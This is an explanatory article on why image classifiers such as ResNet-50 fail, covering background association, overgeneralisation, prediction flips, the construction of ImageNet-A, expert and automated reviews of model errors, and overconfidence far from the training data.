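# Failure modes of image classifiers: overgeneralisation, background association and erratic predictions across viewpoints

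## How an image classifier arrives at a label

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "lawn mower". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, and their scores on the standard test rose so far that some researchers began to call them superhuman. They still make odd mistakes on clear photographs that people label easily. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, examined tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described recurring errors. Classifiers apply a label to things that only share a feature with the labelled object, and they rely heavily on colour and texture. They treat a common background, such as snow, as evidence for an object that often appears in front of it. Their answer can also jump between unrelated classes as an object moves, such as an alligator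 swimming across the frame.

Readers need to know something about how a classifier calculates a label from pixels to judge any explanation of these errors. The calculation is short enough to follow for a single photograph. The example here is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Hendrycks and colleagues used ResNet-50 to select their photographs because it was so widely used. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, layer after layer.

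### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

ResNet-50 gets its list of labels from ImageNet, the standard collection of training photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the version in general use has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, and another 50,000 for validation. The pictures came from Flickr and image search engines, and paid online workers confirmed that each one contained the labelled object. A hand check of 1,500 test images found only five mistakes. The list covers subjects unevenly, with 120 of the 1,000 classes being breeds of dog.

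Researchers usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring label is correct. Kaiming He and colleagues got about 77% from ResNet-50 on the validation photographs by combining its predictions for ten crops of each picture.

That figure applies to pictures collected from the internet in the same way as the training pictures. A difference between training and test pictures is called distribution shift, and it can greatly reduce accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues measured one such shift with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections after a reference network has turned the images into features. It measures the size of the difference but not its kind. The distance between ImageNet's validation and test sets is 0.99. Both sets are about 50 from ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unmodified photographs that they selected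 because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong.

### From a photograph to a 7 by 7 grid

The standard preparation, which *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes, shrinks a photograph until its shorter side measures 256 pixels and then cuts out the central square of 224 by 224. If the photograph shows a beagle on a lawn and is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, the square holds about 57% of the scene. Objects near the left or right edge are removed before the image reaches the network.

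The first layer has 64 filters, each covering a window of 7 by 7 pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values in its window by learned weights and adds up the products. The sum is high where the window contains the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and low elsewhere. The sums form a grid called a feature map, which shows how strongly the pattern is present at each position. The network then replaces negative values in the map with zero.

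The filters move two pixels at a time, so their maps measure 112 by 112. A pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small window and halves the grid again. Sixteen blocks of three convolutions follow, each taking the previous block's maps as input. Later filters therefore respond to increasingly elaborate combinations of earlier patterns. Each block also adds its input to its result. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced this shortcut because very deep networks trained badly without it. Their plain 34-layer network made more errors than their plain 18-layer one, even on the training images.

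| Stage of ResNet-50 | Grid | Feature maps |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Pooling, then 3 blocks | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| 4 blocks | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| 6 blocks | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| 3 blocks | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |

Subsampling, the repeated halving of the grid, saves computation but also affects stability when an object moves by a few pixels. At the end, 49 positions remain, each with 2,048 numbers.

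The features at each position draw on a much larger area of the photograph than a tile 32 pixels on a side. The receptive field of a feature, which is the region of the input that can affect it, grows with every layer. It is 7 pixels wide after the first convolution, 11 after the pooling step, and 19 after the next 3 by 3 convolution, because one step on a coarser grid spans several pixels of the original. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated a width of 483 pixels for the final features of ResNet-50, more than twice the width of the input.

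The figure is an upper limit, though. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that pixels near the centre of the field have far more influence than those near its edge, with the influence falling off roughly as a bell curve. One network in the paper, trained to segment street scenes, had a theoretical field of 505 pixels, but the part with real influence was about 100 pixels across before training and nearly 150 after. If ResNet-50 is similar, a feature depends mostly on its own neighbourhood, which spans more than four of the seven tiles in each direction.

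### From the grid to a label

ResNet-50 now averages each of the 2,048 feature maps over the 49 positions, which leaves one number per map. A last layer turns these averages into a logit for each class, the raw score that the class gets before scores become probabilities. Write A_k(i,j) for the value of feature k at position (i,j), w_ck for the learned weight that connects feature k to class c, and b_c for a constant belonging to the class. The logit is then the constant plus the weighted sum of the averages:

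z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck × (1/49) Σ_ij A_k(i,j)

Both sums are finite, so their order makes no difference. Doing the sum over features first gives

z_c = b_c + (1/49) Σ_ij m_c(i,j), where m_c(i,j) = Σ_k w_ck A_k(i,j)

m_c(i,j) is the evidence for class c at position (i,j), and it can be negative because the weights can be. The logit is the average evidence over the grid plus a constant. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) made this rearrangement in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, but left out the constant because it hardly affected the results.

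The formula gives all 49 positions the same weight of 1/49, whether they lie on the beagle or the lawn. Russakovsky and colleagues found that in the average ImageNet class one object fills only about 36% of the picture, which would be 17 or 18 of the 49 positions.

In an invented example, a beagle covers 12 of the 49 positions, each with evidence of 10 for "beagle". Grass covers the other 37, each with evidence of 4 for "lawn mower", and all other evidence is zero. The average for "beagle" is 120/49, or 2.45, and the average for "lawn mower" is 148/49, or 3.02. "Lawn mower" scores higher because the grass covers more positions, even though each of them contributes less evidence than a position showing the beagle.

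Although the sum splits exactly by position on the grid, it does not split exactly into a contribution from the object's pixels and a contribution from the rest of the image, because deep features draw on distant parts of the image. For example, the evidence at a grass position may depend partly on the dog next to it.

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_d exp(z_d)

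The sum in the denominator runs over all classes, so the probabilities add up to one. If the two classes in the example were the only ones, "lawn mower" would get 64% and "beagle" 36%. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the label is the class with the highest logit, and the network has no "don't know" output.

### What the training labels leave out

The filters and weights start out random, and training adjusts them to lower the cross-entropy loss. For one photograph, the loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gave to the correct class y. The loss is 1.02 at a probability of 36% and 0.11 at 90%. Kaiming He and colleagues ran up to 600,000 rounds of adjustment on 256 images each, or about 120 passes through ImageNet.

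For each photograph, the loss uses only the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. The label names an object, such as a beagle, but doesn't give its location or show which pixels make it a beagle. Russakovsky and colleagues collected boxes around the objects in some 524,000 of the training images, but these were for a separate localisation task, and ordinary classifier training doesn't use them. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, classifiers therefore learn to associate entire images with a class, so background elements that appear often can become associated with it too.

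The formula for the logit makes this precise. A little calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes with the evidence at one position:

∂L/∂m_c(i,j) = (p_c − t_c)/49

Here t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The right-hand side does not contain i or j, so when the network's score for "beagle" is too low, the correction pushes up the beagle evidence equally at all 49 positions, on the grass as much as on the dog. Training photographs of other things on lawns push the same weights in the opposite direction, which keeps grass from counting as evidence of a beagle. If those photographs are scarce, this effect is weak.

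Random cropping during training further weakens the link between label and object. Kaiming He and colleagues resized each picture so that its shorter side was a random length between 256 and 480 pixels, then cut a 224-pixel square from a random place. At the largest setting, the crop covers about a fifth of a square photograph. It can miss a small object and still keep the label for that object.

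### Grad-CAM heatmaps

Much of the evidence about backgrounds and textures includes heatmaps that highlight the parts of a photograph that contributed to a prediction. The best-known method for making them is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It measures how much a small change in each feature map would change the logit for a chosen class. It then weights the maps by these measurements, adds them up, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the resulting grid over the photograph.

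For ResNet-50, the response to feature k is w_ck/49 at every position of the last grid. The heatmap is therefore m_c(i,j) with the negative entries set to zero, up to a constant factor. In a network of this type, Grad-CAM displays actual terms of the sum that produced the logit, which gives it a stronger basis than most methods of explaining a network.

The heatmap supports only a guess about what caused the label. It leaves out the evidence against a class and covers one class at a time, while the label depends on the difference between class scores. A bright patch also doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the colour, outline or texture there. The signal may also have come from outside the patch, because deep features draw on a large area of the image.

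Experiments support these doubts. The direct test of a region's importance is to cover it and measure how far the score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with such occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, which was low but better than the other methods they tried. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that could not use the lower part of its input, yet most CAM-based methods gave that part positive scores. An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trained a model on images carrying an artificial marker. On images without the marker, the Grad-CAM peak still fell on the marker's usual position 92% of the time. The textbook reasonably counts this as a success because it exposes the shortcut, but it also means that the brightest point can lie where the image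 contains nothing relevant.

Heatmaps are most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine pictures of each. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, and a count showed that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They then added female doctors and male nurses to the training set while keeping its size the same, and accuracy on a more balanced set of test pictures rose from 82% to 90%. This improvement, more than the heatmaps, supports the conclusion that the original network used gender as a shortcut.

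### Vision transformers and CLIP

The vision transformer, a later design, cuts the image into patches (49 in the common version, ViT-B/32) and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch with a weighted mixture of all the patches. The network computes new weights for each image. Distant parts of the image can therefore affect one another from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers for this. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels with the same loss gets no more information about where the object is than ResNet-50 does.

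CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, also changes the training data. It is a vision-language model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the internet with their captions. One network encodes the picture and another encodes the caption. Training moves the encodings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a beagle", and CLIP picks the phrase whose encoding is closest to that of the picture. The list of labels is therefore no longer fixed in advance. Captions contain more information than single labels, but they seldom specify where in the frame anything is. Many newer vision-language models attach an image encoder to a large language model and answer in free text.

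These differences barely show on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Taesiri and colleagues measured a top-1 accuracy of 75.75% for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, with a single crop per picture, and 75.03% for a large CLIP model. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, ResNet-50 scored 35%, ViT-B/32 41% and CLIP 88%. Part of CLIP's lead probably comes from its training data, which was drawn from the internet, where drawings and pictures of toys are common. Such pictures are therefore much less of a distribution shift for CLIP.

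## The ImageNet-A photographs and what kinds of error occur

Classifiers get most ordinary ImageNet photographs right, which leaves few clear failures to study. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore collected failures deliberately. ImageNet had too few test pictures for this, since in some classes none would have passed the first filter. They instead gathered photographs from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify wildlife photographs, and relied on the labels and tags users had already supplied.

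### Building ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them so that confusing any two would be a serious error. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, for example, is a worse error than confusing Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They left out classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", classes that often appear as backgrounds, such as "valley", and classes whose appearance had changed since 2012, such as "iPod". Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of these 200 classes.

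The researchers filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They trained one further on the 200 classes, and for the other they ignored the 800 logits for the remaining classes. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence (softmax probability). An even spread over 200 classes would give each one 0.5%, so the correct class could still rank quite high for a photograph that they kept.

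Some confusions, such as that between Persian cat and lynx, were far more common than others. To get a wide variety of mistakes, the researchers kept at most 15 photographs of each confusion. Graduate students memorised the classes so that they would notice a picture that showed two of them, then spent several months selecting from the remaining photographs by hand. According to a dissertation by one of the team, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a photograph passed if it showed a single, recognisable example of its class. The team used a similar filter to build ImageNet-O, a companion set of objects outside the label list.

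The dragonfly class shows how much each step removed:

| Step | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| At most 15 per confusion | 1,452 |
| Selection by hand | 80 |

About one in a thousand downloaded photographs ended up in ImageNet-A, although the team could have added hundreds more with more time. The mistakes were varied. The shortlist had no more than 15 photographs for each pairing of correct and wrong labels, so its 1,452 dragonfly photographs must have received at least 97 different wrong labels.

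### The errors in the catalogue

Many examples of the errors that Hendrycks and colleagues described came from the candidate photographs. In overgeneralisation, a network applies a class label to something that merely shares a feature with that class. The networks labelled metal objects "sundial", bicycles and circles "tricycle", and keyboards and calculators "digital clock". They also labelled thin lines radiating from a point "harvestman", the name of a long-legged relative of spiders.

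The researchers chose photographs of dragonflies to illustrate the reliance on colour and texture. In another example, a network labelled a photograph "banana" with high confidence, but gave the correct label when the researchers altered the colours. This is closer to an experiment, because changing only the colour isolates the cause, which looking at unaltered photographs cannot do. However, it is a single picture.

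Background association led the networks to link wood with nails, snow with shovels and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys. Some cues were objects that often appear with the class, so hummingbird feeders led to the label "hummingbird" and dumpsters to "garbage truck".

Finally, classifiers labelled the swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames. This is a prediction flip, a change of label between two images of the same object that a person would label alike. An alligator, a cliff and a squirrel have no obvious feature in common, so the other three patterns do not readily explain the error.

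The catalogue describes patterns that experienced observers noticed, but does not count how many photographs fit each one. The patterns also overlap. When a classifier labels a metal object "sundial", it may have overgeneralised the concept or relied on texture, since a metallic surface is a texture. Several of the examples include heatmaps, which Basart describes as a variant of Grad-CAM that keeps negative influence and shows it in blue, which is more informative than dropping it.

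### Scores from 2% to 92%

The two networks used for filtering score zero on this set because the researchers removed every photograph they classified correctly, so the informative results come from other networks. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17%. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network of a different design, scored 2.16%, and AlexNet, from 2012, scored 1.77%. Guessing would score 0.5%.

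Networks with different starting weights and different designs make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, these scores would be far higher. For example, if two networks were each right on 90% of photographs and their errors were unrelated, the second would misclassify only one in ten of the photographs that the first got wrong, so the new ResNet-50 would have scored about 90%. The downloaded photographs were probably harder than ImageNet's own, so the expected score should be lower than 90%, but no plausible correction brings it down to 2%.

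The researchers then tried to raise the score:

| Network and change | What the change does | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary training on ImageNet | 2.17% |
| + Places365 | First trains on a large collection of scenes | 1.56% |
| + adversarial training | Makes the network less sensitive to tiny, deliberately harmful distortions | 1.68% |
| + stylised images | Replaces textures with those of artworks | 2.30% |
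| + Cutout | Hides random parts of each picture | 4.4% |
| + Mixup | Blends two pictures and their labels | 6.6% |
| + CutMix | Pastes part of one picture into another | 7.3% |
| + ImageNet-21K | First trains on about 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 | Has 152 layers instead of 50 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | Has 152 layers and redesigned blocks | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | Is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with heavy augmentation | 28.2% |

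Graduate students would get about 90%, by the researchers' own estimate.

Training on stylised images gave the most surprising result. It is meant to stop a network from relying on texture, and it makes networks much more robust to artificial corruptions such as noise, but it added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. The score alone doesn't show whether texture causes few of these failures or whether training on stylised images fails to remove the reliance on texture in real ones.

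Fine-tuning the ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, or 6,000 photographs (about 30 per class), did not help either. The network classified less than 2% of the remaining photographs correctly.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were the most promising way to improve results. Res2Net's results support this, since the 50-layer version already scored 14.59%. The case for transformers is weaker, because DeiT-base was trained with Mixup, which on its own had added about 4 points to ResNet-50's score.

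These scores are now out of date. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared 962 models, of which 801 scored below 30% on ImageNet-A. Many models that scored below 80% on ordinary ImageNet scored close to zero on ImageNet-A. Above that level, ImageNet-A scores rose quickly, and the number of parameters seemed to be the main reason.

By 2025 the best models had passed the human estimate. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced a family of vision-language models of the same name, the largest of which scored 92.6%. Google's SigLIP 2 scored 90.5%. Both results are zero-shot, meaning the models matched pictures to class names, as CLIP does, without training on ImageNet's labels. The human estimate is rough, so these results don't establish that the models see better than graduate students. The photographs also came from public websites,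 so a training set of 5.4 billion web pictures could contain some of them.

Small models still score much lower on ImageNet-A. The smallest Perception Encoder model scored 62.4%, and the smallest SigLIP 2 model in the comparison scored 55.0%. The smallest and largest Perception Encoder models are 30 points apart on ImageNet-A, but only 7 points apart on ordinary ImageNet pictures (78.4% and 85.4%). Model size may not fully explain the gap, because the largest model also uses images at twice the resolution, which should help when the object is small. Other researchers have made cropped versions of ImageNet-A to examine the difficulty caused by small objects.

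*DINOv3* (2025) used linear probing, in which the image encoder stays fixed and a single new layer learns the classes from ImageNet's training set. On ImageNet-A, the largest Perception Encoder model scored 89.0%, DINOv3 86.9% and SigLIP 2 84.6%. DINOv3's encoder learned from images without labels or captions, so captions are not essential for a high score.

With a last layer trained on ImageNet, the largest Perception Encoder model scored about 4 points higher on ordinary ImageNet pictures than in the other test, but 3.6 points lower on ImageNet-A. SigLIP 2 also gained about 4 points on the ordinary pictures and lost almost 6 on ImageNet-A. The comparison is loose because two different teams ran the tests with their own settings. Still, we would expect this pattern if classifiers learn spurious cues from ImageNet's labels, meaning features that predict the label in the training data but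 are not part of what the label means.

### Why ImageNet-A gives no error rates

A model that scores low on ImageNet-A fails on clear photographs, and when many models score low, they share these failures. The scores don't measure how often a classifier would fail on unfiltered photographs or show which kind of failure is most common.

Each step of the selection changed the proportions of the different errors. The choice of classes removed most confusions between similar things. The limit of 15 reduced the frequent confusions but not the rare ones, so a mistake seen 15 times in the downloads could appear as often in the final set as one seen a thousand times. The dragonfly figures don't give an error rate either. About 11% of the downloads survived the ResNet-50 filter, but these included an unknown number of pictures in which the insect was barely recognisable, and the number in the final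 set, 80, depended on how much time the students had.

The score also depends on which models did the filtering. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) built a similar set from ImageNet's validation pictures, using four of the strongest models of the time. It contains 68 photographs on which at least three of the four made an obvious mistake. One of the four, a very large vision transformer called ViT-3B, got none of them right. Most older networks, from AlexNet to the ResNets, got between 10 and 25 right, although they are much worse classifiers overall.

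ImageNet-A has the same bias against ResNet-50. Some of the later improvement, though probably not most of it, could therefore come from models becoming less like ResNet-50. AlexNet scored at least 15% on the 68 photographs but less than 2% on ImageNet-A, which suggests that ImageNet-A is difficult for weak networks in general.

### An expert review of 676 apparent mistakes

Measuring how common each kind of error is requires reviewing every failure on a set of ordinary photographs. Vasudevan and colleagues did this for ViT-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5% on ImageNet. Many of its apparent failures were errors in the labels.

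ImageNet gives each picture one label, but roughly a fifth of the validation pictures have more than one valid label. Peychev and colleagues show a photograph labelled "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence. Predicting "barn" for this photograph is an error under top-1 accuracy but correct under multi-label accuracy, which accepts any class in the picture. Vasudevan and colleagues measured a top-1 accuracy of 76.0% and a multi-label accuracy of 84.8% for a ResNet-50.

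Other labels are wrong. Peychev and colleagues cite an estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that over 5.8% of the validation set is mislabelled, far more than the five errors in 1,500 images that ImageNet's creators found by hand. Part of the gap may come from classes that only a specialist can tell apart. Bird experts have judged that at least 4% of the bird pictures are mislabelled.

Vasudevan and colleagues confirmed that 797 validation pictures have exact copies in the training set, and found that every copy has a different label from the original. A network that had memorised the training label would be marked wrong on the validation picture. When they removed the copies and retrained a ResNet-50, its top-1 accuracy on these pictures rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, while its overall top-1 accuracy stayed at 76.0%.

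The review used 20,000 validation pictures for which an earlier team had recorded all the valid labels it could find. ViT-3B had a multi-label accuracy of 96.3% on them and made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five went through these mistakes, comparing each picture with other validation pictures of the classes in question. Members who were outvoted could argue their case, and sometimes one of them had noticed something that changed the result. In one picture, the model had labelled a plain yellow car a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the label was correct.

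The panel threw out 298 of the 676 mistakes because the prediction was correct, the case was unclear or the original label was at fault. The other 378 stood, and the corrected multi-label accuracy was 97.9%. The panel sorted the remaining errors into four kinds:

| Kind of error | Meaning | Example | Share of the 378 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Confuses two closely similar classes | A wall clock labelled "sundial" | 64.0% |
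| Fine-grained, object outside the label list | Gives an object that has no class of its own the label of a similar class | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" | 14.3% |
| Spurious | Names something that is not there, or that does not resemble the true object | A desk with a monitor and mouse labelled "desktop computer" | 13.8% |
| Non-prototypical | Mistakes an unusual example of one class for another class | A stove labelled "hamper" | 7.9% |

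The panel rated 40.7% of the errors as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. One major error was labelling a piece of dough "jigsaw puzzle", while mistaking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, another dog breed, counted as minor.

These counts, unlike ImageNet-A, can be used to estimate how often errors occur. The panel found 52 spurious errors in 20,000 pictures, or about one in 400, and major errors in roughly one picture in 130. The mistakes in the catalogue were therefore rare for a strong 2022 model on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

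Spurious errors may be more common on images from other sources. ImageNet's validation pictures came from the same sources as its training pictures, so a spurious cue will usually lead to the right answer on them. A classifier that recognises cows by the green pasture will do well as long as the cows stand on pastures. The count of spurious errors therefore misses every case where relying on such a cue produced the right label. However, the definition of a spurious error raises the count, because it includes any prediction that bears no resemblance to the true object, whatever caused it.

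In a few cases Vasudevan and colleagues traced the likely cause of an error by finding the ten training pictures that ViT-3B represented most similarly to the misclassified one. For a picture wrongly labelled "dishwasher", eight of the ten showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view, so the model had in effect learned from the training labels that dirty dishes are a dishwasher. For a hammer labelled "shovel", all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set stood upright or was outdoors.

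A second model, Greedy Soups, made a similar mix of errors. It was built by averaging the weights of several trained networks, and it had a top-1 accuracy of 90.9%, with 249 errors. Of these, 12.9% were spurious and 35.7% were major, and neither share differed statistically significantly from ViT-3B's. On a set of 1,000 pictures, both models beat the best human labeller overall, with multi-label accuracies of 97.8% and 98.6% against 97.4%. The human was slightly better on objects, at 99.0%, but did worse on animals and plants.

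### Sorting the errors of 962 models

A panel can review two models but not hundreds, so Peychev and colleagues automated the sorting of errors. Their program checks each wrong answer against a list of explanations, ordered from most harmless to most serious, and stops at the first one that fits.

1. **Overlapping classes.** The program accepts a prediction whose class includes the labelled one. "Tusker" is an acceptable answer for an African elephant, but "African elephant" is not acceptable for a tusker, which might be a boar.
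2. **Missing labels.** It accepts any class in the multi-label annotations.
3. **Fine-grained errors.** The researchers sorted most of the 1,000 classes into 161 groups that an untrained person might confuse, such as brass instruments. An error is fine-grained if the predicted class and a correct class belong to the same group.
4. **Objects outside the label list.** The program uses CLIP to find the ten most similar training pictures. If at least one belongs to the same group as the prediction, something of that sort is probably in the photograph. CLIP then chooses among related names from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. If the best name is not an ImageNet class, the error belongs here. A photograph labelled "coral reef" showed two butterflyfish, for which ImageNet has no class, and a model had answered "rock beauty", a similar fish.
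5. **Non-prototypical examples.** The program checks whether the panel of Vasudevan and colleagues had listed the picture as an unusual example of its class.
6. **Spurious errors.** From a separate set of multi-label annotations, the researchers extracted 1,019 pairs of dissimilar classes that appear together in more than one picture. An error is spurious if the predicted class and a correct class form such a pair. One model answered "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains that contained no skis.

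Anything left over counts as an unexplained model failure, which the researchers regard as the most severe kind.

The types of error were quite different for organisms and artefacts. ImageNet has 410 classes of organisms, and for some models fine-grained errors made up as much as 88% of the multi-label errors on these classes. Spurious errors made up a small share, which stayed about the same as models improved. The panel's 64% depends heavily on ImageNet's many animal classes, and a classifier for kitchen equipment would have a different mix of errors.

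For the 522 classes of artefacts, fine-grained errors never made up more than about half of all errors. Objects outside the label list accounted for a larger share than they did for organisms, and Peychev and colleagues suggest that this is because pictures of artefacts are often cluttered with other things. The share of spurious errors grew with accuracy and reached 15% in the best models, making them the second-largest category. Their number may not have grown, since better models make fewer errors in total.

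Unexplained failures were also more common among artefacts, but they became a smaller share of errors as models improved. That share fell roughly three times as fast above a multi-label accuracy of about 93% as below it. Models trained on more data had fewer unexplained failures than other models of the same accuracy, while architecture made little difference. On this evidence, better models make fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are milder, at least on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

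### How far the automatic labels agree with the experts

The trends depend on the accuracy of the program's labels, which can be checked against the panel's for the 378 errors of ViT-3B. The program and the panel chose the same category for 231 of them, or 61%. Peychev and colleagues report 73.1% because they leave out the 62 errors that the program could not explain. Even 73.1% is only fair agreement, because most of the errors are fine-grained. Calling every error fine-grained would match the panel 64% of the time, or 69% without those 62.

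The panel and the program often disagreed about which errors were spurious. Of the 52 errors the panel called spurious, the program gave only 7 that label. It attributed 12 to objects outside the label list, called 10 fine-grained and left 23 unexplained. The program labelled 31 errors spurious in total, including those 7. Agreement was little better for Greedy Soups, with 8 matches out of 32.

Peychev and colleagues defend the program by pointing out that many errors have more than one reasonable explanation and that it always picks the mildest. They looked again at the 85 ViT-3B errors that the program had explained differently from the panel, and judged the panel's choice clearly better in only 32. Their defence is fair for the 22 spurious errors that the program put into milder categories, but it does not apply to the 23 for which the program found no explanation.

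The most likely reason for those results is the list of pairs, which can contain only ImageNet classes and so excludes snow, grass and bare wood. The program can detect when a model associates skis with a ski mask, but not when it associates a shovel with snow. The rise in spurious errors among artefacts is therefore a finding about objects that appear together, and provides little evidence about backgrounds.

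The same gap affects the results for ImageNet-A. Peychev and colleagues also applied the program to this dataset, without the checks for missing labels and unusual examples. The program classed at most 6.2% of the errors on artefacts as spurious, less than half the highest share on ordinary ImageNet. This does not show that backgrounds matter less in ImageNet-A than the catalogue implies, because even for the best models the program could explain only about half of the errors, and mistakes caused by snow or wood would mostly be among the unexplained ones.

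## Overgeneralised concepts and confusion between similar classes

Similar labelling errors can come from quite different failures. ImageNet has separate classes for the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees, both large white dogs, so a classifier that confuses them had the right label available but failed to detect a small difference. ImageNet has no class for the chinchilla, so every possible label for one is wrong, and "hamster" is about the closest available. Labelling a metal bracket "sundial" is a third kind of failure, because the two objects have little in common except their material.

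| Error | Is the right label on the list? | What the two things share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained error | Yes | Nearly everything | Kuvasz labelled "Great Pyrenees", French horn labelled "cornet" |
| Nearest class for an unlisted object | No | Much of their appearance | Chinchilla labelled "hamster", doughnut labelled "bagel" |
| Overgeneralisation | Sometimes | One feature | Metal labelled "sundial", thin radiating lines "harvestman", circles "tricycle", keyboards "digital clock" |

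The boundaries are not sharp. A doughnut and a bagel are both ring-shaped and brown, and people could disagree about whether that is one feature or a general resemblance. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel had no separate category for overgeneralisation. Many such errors would count as spurious under its definitions, so its figures don't show how common overgeneralisation is.

### How one feature comes to stand for a class

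A class's logit is a weighted sum of averaged features, so the weights define a direction in feature space, and the logit rises steadily as an image's features move in that direction. The usual features of a sundial, for example, don't have to appear together, because a lot of one feature can make up for the absence of the others.

Training corrects this only where the training photographs expose it. For one photograph, the loss changes with the weight w_ck, which connects feature k to class c, at the rate

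∂L/∂w_ck = (p_c − t_c) × a_k

where a_k is the average of feature k over the grid, and p_c and t_c have the same meaning as in the earlier formula for the loss. A photograph of something else lowers the "sundial" weight for metal only if it contains metal, and only in proportion to the probability that the network gave to "sundial".

In an invented network with two classes, "sundial" has a weight of 3 for metal and 3 for a pointer. "Frying pan" has a weight of 2 for metal and 5 for a handle. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0).

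| Photograph | Features present | "Sundial" logit | "Frying pan" logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundial | Metal, pointer | 6 | 2 | "Sundial", 98% |
| Frying pan | Metal, handle | 3 | 7 | "Frying pan", 98% |
| Metal bracket | Metal | 3 | 2 | "Sundial", 73% |

The network labels both kinds of training photograph correctly, with a loss of only 0.018 each. A sundial photograph raises the "sundial" weight for metal by 0.018 times the learning rate, and a frying pan photograph lowers it by the same amount. With equal numbers of each, the changes cancel and the weight stays at 3. A photograph of a bracket, labelled as its own class, would lower the weight about 40 times as much as a frying pan photograph does, but this training set has none.

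This mechanism fits the examples that Hendrycks and colleagues gave, although they did not test the shared features one at a time.

Classifiers confuse similar classes because these share most of their features and differ in only a few small places. Suppose two breeds differ only at the ears, which cover 2 of the 49 grid positions, and the evidence for the correct breed is 10 points higher at each of those positions. Averaging over the grid leaves a logit difference of only 20/49, or 0.41, which gives the correct breed a probability of about 60% against the other. Training can increase the weights on such details, but only if the labels are reliable, and people often mislabel similar species.

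### High confidence far from the training data

The bracket scored 73%, and more metal would have raised the score. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something similar happens in a broad family of networks. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A network made of ReLUs, convolutions, pooling and shortcuts, such as ResNet-50, divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

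The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the scaled input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, each logit changes linearly with α. The class whose logit has the largest slope gains a growing lead over the others, and its softmax probability approaches 100%. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in the same region. Such a match is very unlikely in a normally trained network.

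If the "sundial" logit rises by 3 for each unit of α and the "frying pan" logit by 2, their difference is α. The probability of "sundial" is then 1/(1 + exp(−α)):

| α | Probability of "sundial" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 7 | 99.9% |

Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only means α has to be larger. Rejecting low-confidence predictions also fails, because the confidence here is high.

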